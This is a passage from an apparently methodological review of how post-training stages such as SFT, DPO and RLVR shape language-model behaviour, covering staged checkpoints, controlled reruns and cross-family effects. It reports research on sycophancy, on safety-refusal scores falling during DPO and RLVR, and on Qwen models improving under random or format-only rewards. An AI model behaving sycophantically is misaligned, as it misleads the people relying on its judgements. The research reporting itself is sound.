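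On Lambert and colleagues' safety tests, for example, Tülu 3 8B scores 85.5 and Meta's instruct model scores 75.2. On MMLU, Meta's model leads 71.2 to 68.2. Pretraining can't explain either gap. But the two recipes differ in their data, their algorithms and many other ways, and Meta has not released its post-training data, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gaps. The Tülu team also used these tests to develop its recipe, which gives its models an advantage on them.

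### Following one model through its stages

Lambert and colleagues released the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, along with the post-training data and code. They could not release Llama's pretraining data, which belongs to Meta. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied a modified Tülu 3 recipe to the institute's own base models and published everything from the pretraining data onwards, including thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues released the same range of materials for Olmo 3, a family that branches into Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models.

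Most public sequences of this kind come from the Allen Institute. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, lists ten, nine of which the institute made. Hugging Face built the tenth, Zephyr, on a Mistral base. Much of the evidence about the effects of SFT or DPO therefore comes from the way one institute does them.

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ be a model's scores before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The total change splits into three parts:

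s₃ − s₀ = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂)

Each bracket is the change from adding one stage to the previous checkpoint. The developers' own safety scores illustrate why this is useful. They average six tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and some of the tests also check that it accepts harmless ones.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
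| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

Safety fell during DPO in all seven models and fell again during RLVR in six. A comparison of the base and final models would not show this decline. The stage with the larger drop varied by model. DPO accounts for 5.9 of the 7.6 points that Tülu 3 8B lost, and RLVR for 6.0 of the 7.9 points that OLMo 2 32B lost.

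Both teams built their preference pairs by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate responses for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, none of which is about avoiding harm. DPO on other preferences might well have raised the safety scores, so these results don't show that DPO as a method makes models less safe.

*Coopshift* applies the same design to seven sequences from several developers. Copies of each checkpoint played repeated games against each other, such as one in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. Players saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after the final stage, so about seven of the ten added points appeared by the end of SFT. All players in a game used the same checkpoint, so each new stage changed a player's partners as well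 as the player, and these figures describe groups of identical models.

### Does a fact-checking model doubt people with lower-status jobs?

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) combines both designs to study whether post-training makes a model more likely to judge a claim false when the person posting it has a lower-status job.

They took claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated and presented them as social-media posts from invented people. Each profile had a randomly drawn age, gender, origin, job, number of followers and other attributes, with education and job drawn together to keep the profiles plausible. Service workers and manual labourers counted as lower-status, and accountants, executives and physicians as higher-status. The main test put the job in a natural-sounding bio, such as "Line cook in Columbus", and a secondary test put it in a labelled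 "Occupation" field on a card.

Because the profiles are random, the study can measure how a poster's job affects a given model's judgement. Nobody randomised the training, so the comparison between recipes is still observational.

For each prompt, the researchers read off the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False" as its next word and calculated

p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

They then converted p to probit units, a scale based on the bell curve. Near p = 0.5, a change of 0.01 on this scale is about 0.4 percentage points. The *job gap* is the score for lower-status posters minus the score for higher-status posters on the same claim, so a positive gap means more doubt about lower-status posters. The outcome of interest is the change in this gap from the base model to the final one:

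Δ = gap_final − gap_base

The cross-developer test used 1,792 claims and 30,466 prompts for each checkpoint. It covered six families: Llama 3.1 70B with Meta's post-training, Tülu 3 70B, OLMo 2 32B, Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B.

A family had to pass three checks before its result counted. The model had to put at least half of its probability on the words "True" and "False". Without a profile, it had to separate true claims from false ones by at least 0.5 probit units. As a positive control, it also had to show more doubt about a poster with two earlier posts rated false. Gemma 3 failed this control when the profile was a card.

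Training also changes how models react to details that can't matter, such as a poster's favourite colour. AlDahoul and Zaki used these reactions to estimate how far a gap drifts for no relevant reason. They split the colours, star signs, seasons and pets in the profiles into arbitrary halves, which gave twelve meaningless contrasts, and measured how much each one changed between the base and final models. Their estimate of drift is

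σ²_drift = max(0, mean of Δ²_split − mean of SE²_split)

Here Δ_split is the change in one meaningless contrast and SE_split is its standard error. The subtraction removes the part of the squared changes that sampling error alone would produce. A job effect counted only if

Δ − 1.96 √(SE² + σ²_drift) > 0

These are the results with the job in the bio:

| Model | Post-training | Change in job gap |
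|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | −0.002 |
| Tülu 3 70B, same Llama base | Tülu 3 | +0.021 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Based on Tülu 3 | +0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B | Each developer's own | +0.003 to +0.012 |

Only Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 passed the drift test, with intervals of +0.007 to +0.036 and +0.002 to +0.044. The effects are small, a little under one percentage point.

### What the two Llama recipes show

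The most informative comparison is between the two Llama models. With B for the base model's job gap, and F_T and F_M for the final gaps under the Tülu and Meta recipes:

(F_T − B) − (F_M − B) = F_T − F_M = 0.021 − (−0.002) = 0.023

B drops out of the comparison, along with any error in measuring it, because both models started with whatever Llama learned about line cooks and accountants in pretraining.

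OLMo 2 extends the comparison to a second base. Arranged by base and recipe, the evidence looks like this:

| | Meta's recipe | Tülu-type recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | −0.002 | +0.021 |
| OLMo 2 32B base | no such model | +0.023 |

AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that the effect depends on the recipe and not the base model. The table supports this, but it doesn't include Meta's recipe applied to OLMo 2, which would have been a useful test. If that model also showed +0.023, the base model would matter.

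Other results from the study complicate the conclusion. When the job appeared on a card, the change was +0.032 for Tülu 3 but only +0.001 for OLMo 2. The smaller OLMo 2 7B, which had a very similar recipe, showed no reliable change even with the bio (+0.011 on one set of claims and −0.007 on another). In a secondary analysis of party labels, the direction of the change depended on the base model, as training made both Llama models relatively more doubtful of Republican posters and OLMo 2 relatively more doubtful of Democratic ones.

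The two Tülu-type recipes also differ. For OLMo 2 32B, Walsh and colleagues filtered the SFT data down to 866,138 prompts, collected new preference pairs and used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. These differences make it a little more impressive that the bio result appeared in both models, but they also add possible reasons for the disagreement on the card.

The paper also states that the effect appears "only" with the Tülu recipe, which is harder to support. Among Qwen2.5, Mistral Small and Gemma 3, two families had estimates above +0.010. Even without Gemma, which failed a check, at least one usable family had an estimate about half the size of Tülu's. That family was counted as showing no effect because its estimate missed a threshold, which doesn't establish that the effect was zero.

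To show that two recipes differ, researchers need to test the difference itself. The interval for Tülu 3 implies a standard error of about 0.0074. Suppose another family's estimate is +0.011 with the same standard error, and the errors are independent. The difference is then 0.010, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to +0.03, so the two recipes could easily have the same effect. The same calculation for the two Llama models gives an interval from just above zero to about +0.04. The data therefore give reasonable support for a difference between Tülu's recipe and Meta's, but much less for one between Tülu's and the other recipes.

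AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters. Without the base versions, though, we can't tell how training changed any of these gaps.

### Where in training the change appeared

In Tülu 3 70B, the change from the base model was +0.012 after SFT, +0.016 after DPO and +0.021 after RLVR. More than half of the total change had appeared by the end of SFT. The later increases are small compared with the uncertainty of the total, so it is unclear whether DPO and RLVR added anything.

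AlDahoul and Zaki looked more closely at OLMo 2 32B, using profiles that differed only in the job. On 400 new claims, the gap was −0.009 for the base model (slightly lenient towards lower-status posters) and +0.014 for the final model. Most of the shift had happened by the end of SFT, when the gap was +0.010.

They also asked whether training had taught the model to detect jobs or to treat them differently. They recorded the model's internal activity just before its answer and averaged the difference between lower-status and higher-status versions of each profile to get a "status direction". A simple classifier could identify the job from this activity almost perfectly at every stage, including in the base model, so SFT had not taught the model to detect jobs.

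The researchers then pushed the activity along this direction. In the later layers of the base model, a push towards lower status made "True" more likely. After SFT, the same kind of push made "False" more likely, and this effect grew through DPO and RLVR. Random pushes of the same size had much weaker effects. An earlier exploratory run had suggested this pattern, and the result is more convincing because the researchers fixed their predictions before testing it on the new claims.

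Since the SFT data is public, AlDahoul and Zaki could also search it for a cause. Lower-status jobs appeared in 0.43% of user messages and professional jobs in 3.11%. Only 57 messages attributed a claim to someone with a named lower-status job. No source in the dataset stood out for pairing such jobs with doubtful replies, though the search was unreliable for long conversations. They think the cause is probably spread across the data. Finding it would require repeating SFT with and without the suspected parts.

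### Three ways to get a false result

The same project produced several apparent findings that later turned out to be wrong, and AlDahoul and Zaki describe three causes.

One was an adjustment for improved accuracy. Post-training made the models better at separating true claims from false ones, which might enlarge every gap in proportion. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied the base model's gap by the improvement, s, before subtracting it:

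adjusted change = gap_final − s × gap_base

For OLMo 2 7B, s was about 2.5, and the adjusted change was +0.069 although the raw change was only +0.011. These figures imply gaps of roughly −0.039 before training and −0.028 after it. The model was lenient towards lower-status posters both times, but the adjustment made it look as if training had created strong suspicion of them. The researchers now treat the raw change as the main result.

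Drift was another cause. Training changed one model's response to a favourite-colour emoji by as much as 0.029, more than the effect of the poster's job in either Tülu 3 or OLMo 2. A study that varied only the job could not have shown that a change this large can be meaningless.

The test also stopped working on some models without any obvious sign. Five of the 11 models the project tried failed at least one check. OLMo 2 1B and Tülu 3 8B could barely tell true claims from false ones, and Olmo 3.1 32B, after post-training, put at most 3% of its probability on the words "True" and "False". All of them still produced numbers that looked like effects. The checks were necessary, but they removed most of the other models trained with Tülu-type recipes, so the positive result rests on two models.

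### Four versions of Llama in conversation

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how four models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, talk to other models: Meta's instruct model, the DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3, and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, R1-Distill. The two Tülu models are stages of one recipe, so the four models represent three recipes.

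In each conversation, one model replied to a forum post and another replied to both the post and the first reply. The researchers ran all 16 ordered pairs of models on 100,000 posts. The table gives the percentage of second replies whose last paragraph contained any of 18 hedging phrases, such as "perhaps" or "I think".

| First reply from | Meta Instruct responds | Tülu 3 DPO responds | Tülu 3 final responds | R1-Distill responds |
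|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu 3 final | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1-Distill | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

The main result, in the last column, is that R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself but only 16% of its replies to a Tülu model, a difference of 18.22 percentage points before rounding.

This contrast varies the conversation partner's recipe, while the responding model, R1-Distill, has the same weights in both conditions. The 18 points therefore measure how strongly R1-Distill reacts to differently trained partners, whose text might differ in tone, length or layout, and not how reasoning distillation changed its own tendency to hedge.

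Reading across a row, where the partner stays the same, shows how a model's own recipe affects its hedging. The highest and lowest rates in each row are 18 to 20 points apart, so this effect is about as large as the headline effect. The two Tülu checkpoints never differ by more than 2 points, which suggests that RLVR had little effect on hedging.

These numbers are only as reliable as the list of phrases used to detect hedging. Zhang and colleagues compared the list with another language model's judgements and found only fair agreement on the Llama conversations (Cohen's κ = 0.38), but higher agreement on conversations between models from four different families (κ = 0.70). If a recipe makes a model write "I think" even when it isn't softening a claim, the list will still count the phrase as hedging. This error largely cancels in comparisons that keep the responder the same, unless the partner's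 text changes how often the responder uses the phrase this way, but it doesn't cancel in comparisons between responders with different recipes.

The results depend even more on which part of the reply is measured. R1-Distill hedged in 22% of its final paragraphs, the lowest rate of the four models, but in 93% of its full replies, by far the highest. Most of its hedging was in the reasoning before its conclusion.

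Zhang and colleagues conclude that the post-training recipe affects behaviour more than the model family does, because the largest contrast within Llama exceeds the largest contrast between families. With 100,000 posts per pair, chance is very unlikely to explain an 18-point difference. But the largest contrast tends to be bigger when more contrasts are compared, and it also depends on how varied the models are.

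The Llama experiment alone allows 24 comparisons of the same responder across two partners. Meta's model and the two Tülu models changed by at most 6 to 8 points between partners, while R1-Distill changed by 18. The comparison between families used ordinary instruct models and included no reasoning model like R1-Distill.

Another result shows how much the paper's findings depend on R1-Distill. The researchers measured how much three models differed in their use of conversational phrases, using a score that is 0 when all three behave identically. Three models from different families scored 0.034. Meta's Llama, a Tülu model and R1-Distill scored 0.251, but the score fell to 0.005 when the final Tülu model replaced R1-Distill. So the study gives good evidence that one unusual recipe can matter more than family, but not that recipes usually do.

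### Why a stage's effect depends on the stages before it

Staged releases divide a recipe into smaller parts, but each stage still combines an algorithm, a dataset and many settings. The stages also come in a fixed order, which limits what can be learned by subtracting the results before a stage from those after it.

Suppose a base model gives up 20% of its right answers when a user objects, 25% after SFT, and 35% after SFT and DPO. DPO appears to add 10 points, but researchers can't tell from the three released checkpoints whether it would do so without SFT. They would also need a version of the base model trained with only DPO. If that model gave up 30%, DPO would add 10 points either way. If it gave up 20%, DPO would have no effect on its own, and the 10 points would come from combining it with SFT.

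Olmo 3's RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, but Ettinger and colleagues trained them on a separate dataset, so a comparison with the Instruct model reflects differences in the data as well as in the earlier stages.

Lambert and colleagues directly tested whether the starting point matters by running RLVR on school mathematics problems from both an SFT checkpoint and a stronger DPO checkpoint. Both models could reach the same reward on the training problems, but the one started from SFT had to move further from its original behaviour. Starting from a stronger model usually gave better results on new problems.

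Earlier stages can also determine what a later stage contains. Some of the Tülu preference pairs include responses written by the Tülu SFT model, so different SFT data would have led to different DPO data. Developers can also change the recipe in response to results. After one round of RLVR, Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B was worse at mathematics than an earlier development version. They added a second round on school mathematics and a third on harder problems, and the scores rose. The estimated effect of RLVR on this model therefore partly reflects the decision to continue training until the scores were good enough.

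This kind of selection makes stages look more effective on the benchmarks developers watch. For example, the Tülu team saved its 8B model every 100 steps during RLVR and released the checkpoint that did best on mathematics and instruction following. Such selection is less of a concern for outcomes nobody was monitoring, such as doubt about line cooks.

Even then, the public checkpoint for each stage usually comes from a single run. AlDahoul and Zaki repeated their OLMo 2 test on new claims, so the choice of claims probably didn't produce the result, but every test used the same trained weights. Another run of the same recipe might have given a different job gap. Ordinary benchmark scores do vary between runs. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70B SFT model with three random seeds, got averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and released the best one.

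## What happens when researchers rerun the training themselves?

The developers of public checkpoints chose the training settings, often changing several at once, and each checkpoint usually comes from a single run. Researchers can't fix either problem by choosing different checkpoints to compare, but they can address both by redoing some of the training. Most can't afford to repeat pretraining, though a university group can often afford to fine-tune a public base model.

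### How a controlled rerun works

Researchers usually rerun training to test a claim drawn from public models. They run a small version of the ideal experiment, in which they fix the base model, vary one factor, such as the instruction data, and repeat each version with several seeds. They then compare their models with the public ones. If their copy of the original recipe produces a model that behaves differently from the original, the experiment may not explain the behaviour seen in the public models.

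Often two factors are tangled together. Suppose one developer fine-tuned base A on dataset 1, and another fine-tuned base B on dataset 2. Let Y(b, d) be the score of base b after training on dataset d. The difference between the two public models is:

Y(B, 2) − Y(A, 1) = [Y(B, 2) − Y(A, 2)] + [Y(A, 2) − Y(A, 1)]

The first bracket is the effect of the base and the second is the effect of the data. Both contain Y(A, 2), the score of a model that nobody has released. *Cross-tuning* supplies this score by fine-tuning each base on both datasets.

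### Does instruction tuning cause cognitive biases?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement, such as preferring a certain reward to an uncertain one that is worth more on average. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared released models on three such biases and found them stronger in instruction-tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4. This suggested that instruction tuning might be the cause.

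Three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, then tested this idea in a controlled experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They measured each bias by giving a model two versions of a question. In an anchoring test, for example, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some equipment to assign to a project. In one version, the model must first say whether it intends to assign more than 74%. The bias score is the scaled difference between the two answers. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model's answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers typically do.

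The researchers started with two public models and their fine-tuned versions. One was T5 11B, an older Google model whose fine-tuned version is Flan-T5. The other was OLMo 7B, an early member of the Allen Institute's OLMo family.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
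| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

(*Belief bias* is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable and not by whether it is valid.)

Fine-tuning raised all three scores in T5, but in OLMo it lowered two of them below zero. The two models differ in both their base and their instruction data, so either difference could explain the contrast.

Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both base models on both datasets. Flan, the dataset behind Flan-T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Tülu 2, the dataset behind the fine-tuned OLMo, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. The researchers trained each combination with three random seeds and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

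To save compute, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. A run on four GPUs still took about five days for OLMo and ten for T5, so the 12 runs would take roughly three months on one four-GPU machine.

### How much the seed matters

The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. The three OLMo models trained on Tülu 2 scored almost the same on the MMLU knowledge test (45%, 46% and 45%), but their scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore report either a strong preference for change or a human-like preference for the status quo, depending on the seed.

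This is one of the most extreme cases, but the noise is substantial overall. Across the four combinations and 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averages about 0.10, while the bias scores, averaged over seeds, are only about 0.09 from zero. Itzhak and colleagues call the variability moderate and report that it is only slightly larger than for subject scores within MMLU. For a single bias, though, it can easily hide the effect of a recipe change. With three runs per recipe, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is 0.10 × √(2/3), or about 0.08. Because three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise, the difference would need to exceed about 0.2 to be clearly distinguishable from it.

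More test questions would not reduce the variation between seeds. Itzhak and colleagues treat any score within 0.088 of zero as neutral, a threshold they derived from the 1,000 test cases per bias. This threshold accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of seed, which moves the scores by more than 0.088 on average.

### Base or instruction data?

Averaging over seeds and looking at many biases together reduces the problem. These are the averages for two of the 32 biases:

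| Bias and base | Tülu 2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments), OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments), T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion, OLMo | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Loss aversion, T5 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

For belief bias, changing the base model from OLMo to T5 raises the score by about 0.3 with either dataset, while changing the dataset has almost no effect. All six OLMo runs scored below zero and all six T5 runs scored above it, so differences between random seeds are very unlikely to explain the gap between the models.

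Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, follows the opposite pattern. The base hardly matters, and training on Tülu 2 instead of Flan raises the score by 0.28 in OLMo and 0.19 in T5. Every Tülu 2 run scored higher than every Flan run, though in one case only by 0.01. (The original fine-tuned OLMo, which also learned from Tülu 2, scored −0.02, so this effect may depend on the cheaper training method.)

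To summarise all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked whether models sat closer to others with the same base or to others with the same data. One of their measures is the *silhouette score*. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its score is

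s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the result for a grouping is the average over models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and it is near 0 when they overlap. The researchers calculated it once with one score per bias and once with a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios in which the tests present most biases.

| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
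| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The study's main result is that models cluster more by base than by instruction data, though all the silhouette scores are low. When each model is represented by one score per bias, models that share a base are about 11% closer together than models that don't, and models that share instruction data are about 4% closer.

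The averages for individual biases are similarly mixed. The base model made the larger difference for 18 of the 32 biases, the data made the larger difference for 13, and one was a tie. The average effect was about 0.10 for the base and 0.07 for the data, and seed noise alone would produce about 0.05. These results support the claim that the base mattered more in this experiment, but they are much weaker support for the researchers' statement that instruction tuning makes "only minor adjustments".

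Itzhak and colleagues tested for significance by shuffling the group labels 100 times. Grouping by base beat at least 95% of the shuffles in both versions, while grouping by data did so only in the version with one score per scenario. This test is easier to pass than it looks, because both groupings keep the three runs of each combination together, and those runs should resemble each other whatever the reason. The gap between the two groupings matters more, and they report no test of it.

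### The check on Llama 2 and Mistral

Using LoRA and the smaller Flan dataset could have biased the comparison towards the base model. If this lighter fine-tuning changes a model less than full-scale fine-tuning does, the results will stay closer to the base model's, and the fine-tuning data will seem to matter less.

Itzhak and colleagues chose their training settings mainly by MMLU accuracy, and their reruns recovered at least 85% of the original models' improvement on that test. The reruns reproduced the biases less well. Across the 32 biases, the correlation between the original model and the average of its three reruns was 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo. Some of the original models' largest biases were much weaker in the reruns. Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group) and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while its reruns averaged 0.19 on both.

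The researchers also checked the result without LoRA, using six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned. Three used Llama 2 7B as their base and three used Mistral 7B, and each was trained on either Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, a set of shared chatbot conversations. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by data.

The agreement is encouraging, but the check is weaker than the main experiment. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible split would come up by chance one time in ten. The data are also observational and confounded. One group fine-tuned all three Mistral models and other groups fine-tuned the Llama models, so sorting the models by base also sorts them by who fine-tuned them.

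### What became of the original claim

The cross-tuning result is compatible with *Instructed to Bias* because the two studies measure different effects. *Instructed to Bias* compared models with and without instruction tuning. The cross-tuning experiment compared only instruction-tuned models, to test whether the differences between them came from the base model or the choice of tuning data. The two findings can both hold if fine-tuning brings out biases and the base model influences which ones appear. Nearly all of the two base models' scores were close to zero before fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

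Itzhak and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining creates "latent" biases, which fine-tuning then reveals. That is plausible, but they did not measure latent bias directly, and a base model may also score near zero because it isn't answering the question.

The size of each factor's effect also depends on which base models and datasets the researchers compare. T5 and OLMo have different architectures, sizes and pretraining data, so "pretraining" here stands for every difference between them before fine-tuning. Flan and Tülu 2 are both general-purpose instruction sets, and neither was designed to change cognitive biases. Data designed to remove a bias might have a much larger effect. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that efforts to reduce biases may work better if they start at pretraining, but they didn't test any method of reducing them.

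It also included only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the models the original claim was based on, such as GPT-4, had also gone through reinforcement learning, so how reinforcement learning affects these biases is still an open question.

### SFT and DPO on the same base

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the choice of algorithm, first with public models and then with their own training runs. They studied sycophancy and repetition (getting stuck producing the same text) to find out whether post-training changes the internal structure behind such a behaviour or only how the model uses that structure.

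For each model and behaviour, the researchers trained a simple classifier to find a few dozen neurons whose activity distinguishes responses that show the behaviour from those that don't. They then found the main directions in which this activity varies. They call the subspace formed by these directions a *chart*.

The public comparison covered repetition in ten base/instruct pairs from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The instruct model was less prone to repeat itself in nine pairs, but the internal changes had no common direction. The researchers measured how cleanly the chart separates repetitive text from other text. Separation improved in four pairs and got worse in six when measured by how active the neurons were, and improved in five and got worse in five when measured by how much the neurons contributed to their layer's output. Artificially strengthening the relevant activity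 had a larger effect on repetition in the instruct model than in its base in seven pairs, and a smaller effect in three.

Wang and colleagues point out that these pairs differ in data mix, training length and other details as well as in the algorithm. The mixed results could mean that post-training has no consistent internal effect, or that each recipe has its own consistent effect.

In the controlled experiments, the researchers trained a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of contrasting responses to the same prompts, with 3,480 pairs for sycophancy and about 756,000 for repetition. SFT used one response from each pair, and DPO used both, with the SFT response as the preferred one. They used each method both to increase the behaviour and to reduce it. They also ran DPO on the SFT-trained models.

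They then measured how much of the original chart survived:

S = ‖U₀ᵀUₜ‖² / r

U₀ and Uₜ contain the chart's directions before and after training, and r is the number of directions. The double bars mean squaring the entries of the product and adding them up. S is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Aim of training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
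| More repetition | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Less repetition | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| More sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

SFT changed the chart much more than DPO in all four cases, and DPO after SFT did not reverse the change. A model might still recover lost abilities at that stage. Wang and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can repair some of the forgetting that SFT causes. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the model's internal structure, while reward optimisation, their name for methods like DPO, mostly reweights what is already there.

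The public pairs show only the combined effect of all the stages, so they could not have supported any statement of this kind. In the controlled runs, all the models for a given behaviour shared a base model and a source of responses, so differences between companies' datasets can't explain the result. The researchers could also compare DPO on the same data with and without SFT first, which released checkpoints seldom allow.

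### Was it the algorithm or the amount of training?

Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO, and they ran SFT for 100 to 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. Their optimiser's step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so multiplying the two ratios suggests that SFT could have moved the weights about 33 to 200 times as far.

The models' behaviour also changed by very different amounts. On the study's scale for sycophantic preference, the SFT models scored 0.65 after training for more sycophancy and 0.33 after training for less. The DPO models scored 0.47 and 0.44. The DPO model trained for more repetition repeated itself slightly less than the one trained for less (0.40 against 0.43), although the probability it assigned to repetitive text did move in the intended direction. A method that barely changes a behaviour would probably leave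 the structure behind it mostly intact.

An early checkpoint supports this reading. After six of the 60 DPO steps, S was 0.95 for sycophancy. Both S and the probability of a sycophantic answer were the same to four decimal places whether training aimed to increase or decrease sycophancy. Training had probably changed almost nothing by then, so 0.95 may be close to the highest value the method can give for a new checkpoint. By the end of training, S had fallen only to 0.94.

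A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints at which the behaviour had changed by the same amount. It would also need more seeds, since every run in the study used the same one. The agreement between the four cases makes it unlikely that chance produced the whole gap, but the experiment can't show how much of it is due to the algorithm, because it compares one SFT setup with one much gentler DPO setup. None of the runs used reinforcement learning with a separate reward, so the conclusion about "reward optimisation" in general goes further than the evidence.

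### What researchers give up to make a rerun affordable

Rerunning the training removes confounders only if the new runs hold everything else fixed, as the learning rates in that study illustrate. Researchers also have to simplify the recipe to make the runs affordable, so the effect they measure may not hold for the original recipe.

Researchers most often simplify the training by using a smaller model. König and colleagues describe several cases where this fails. A formula fitted to small models may stop working when the mix of pretraining data changes. Researchers using a small-scale experiment to choose between two datasets may pick the better one under one group of settings and the worse one under another. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, researchers can't learn anything about its causes from smaller models. They can't tell from the small experiments alone whether they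 are in one of these situations, so someone has to train at least one larger model.

Researchers can instead keep the full-size model and use a substitute for the treatment. The privacy studies that König and colleagues criticise do this by fine-tuning a finished model on private documents rather than pretraining on them. This overstates leakage, partly because fine-tuning trains on the documents repeatedly, and partly because it comes last, so the model sees no later text that might make it forget them. A developer who relied on these studies might accept a worse model to fix a privacy problem that was smaller than it seemed.

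More seeds would not correct this error. A fine-tuning study that assigned documents at random and repeated every run 20 times could give a very precise estimate, but only of the effects of fine-tuning.

To save money, some researchers also substitute an estimate for the full benchmark score, using only a small subset of the questions. König and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates fail for the best-performing models, so a study that relied on them could overlook the most successful recipe.

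Researchers can answer some questions about data without a substitute treatment by planting test documents in a real pretraining run. They write a set of documents and decide by coin toss which ones go into the training data. Afterwards, someone uses the model's output to guess which documents were included. With 1,000 documents, blind guessing would get about 500 right and rarely more than 530. A score of 600 would therefore show that the model's output contains information about its training data.

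Planting documents in the training data measures leakage under the conditions that matter, and a single run is enough. But all the planted documents change the same weights, so one may affect how well the model remembers another. Planting them can also reduce the model's accuracy, by anything from a negligible amount to about 5% in the work that König and colleagues review. The documents have to be added before or during pretraining, so only the people running pretraining can do the experiment.

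## Does an effect found in one model family hold in another?

A controlled rerun shows what a change to a recipe did to the models in the experiment. Researchers usually want to say something broader, for example that DPO makes language models more sycophantic. That is true only if the effect is similar in models they didn't test.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

Suppose DPO on the same preference data raises sycophancy from 20% to 30% in family A and lowers it from 30% to 20% in family B. The average effect is zero. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that DPO doesn't affect sycophancy, which is wrong for both families. The average also depends on which families the sample includes. With three families like A and one like B, it would be +5 points.

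The treatment effect τ(a, y; ψ) belongs to one recipe, ψ. A study that pools k families estimates something else:

(1/k) × [τ(a, y; ψ₁) + … + τ(a, y; ψₖ)]

Adding families makes this average more precise, but König and colleagues point out that it can also make the result less applicable to any particular recipe.

An *effect modifier* is a feature of the recipe that changes the size of a treatment's effect. Unlike confounding, effect modification remains even in a perfect experiment. If families A and B respond to DPO in opposite ways because their pretraining data differ, randomising DPO within each family would give opposite estimates, both correct.

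### Random rewards that improved Qwen

The best-known example concerns RLVR, which normally rewards a model for correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. It used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The table gives the gains on the MATH-500 benchmark for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics that scored 49.4% before training.

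| Reward | Which responses earned it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The same, but only on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

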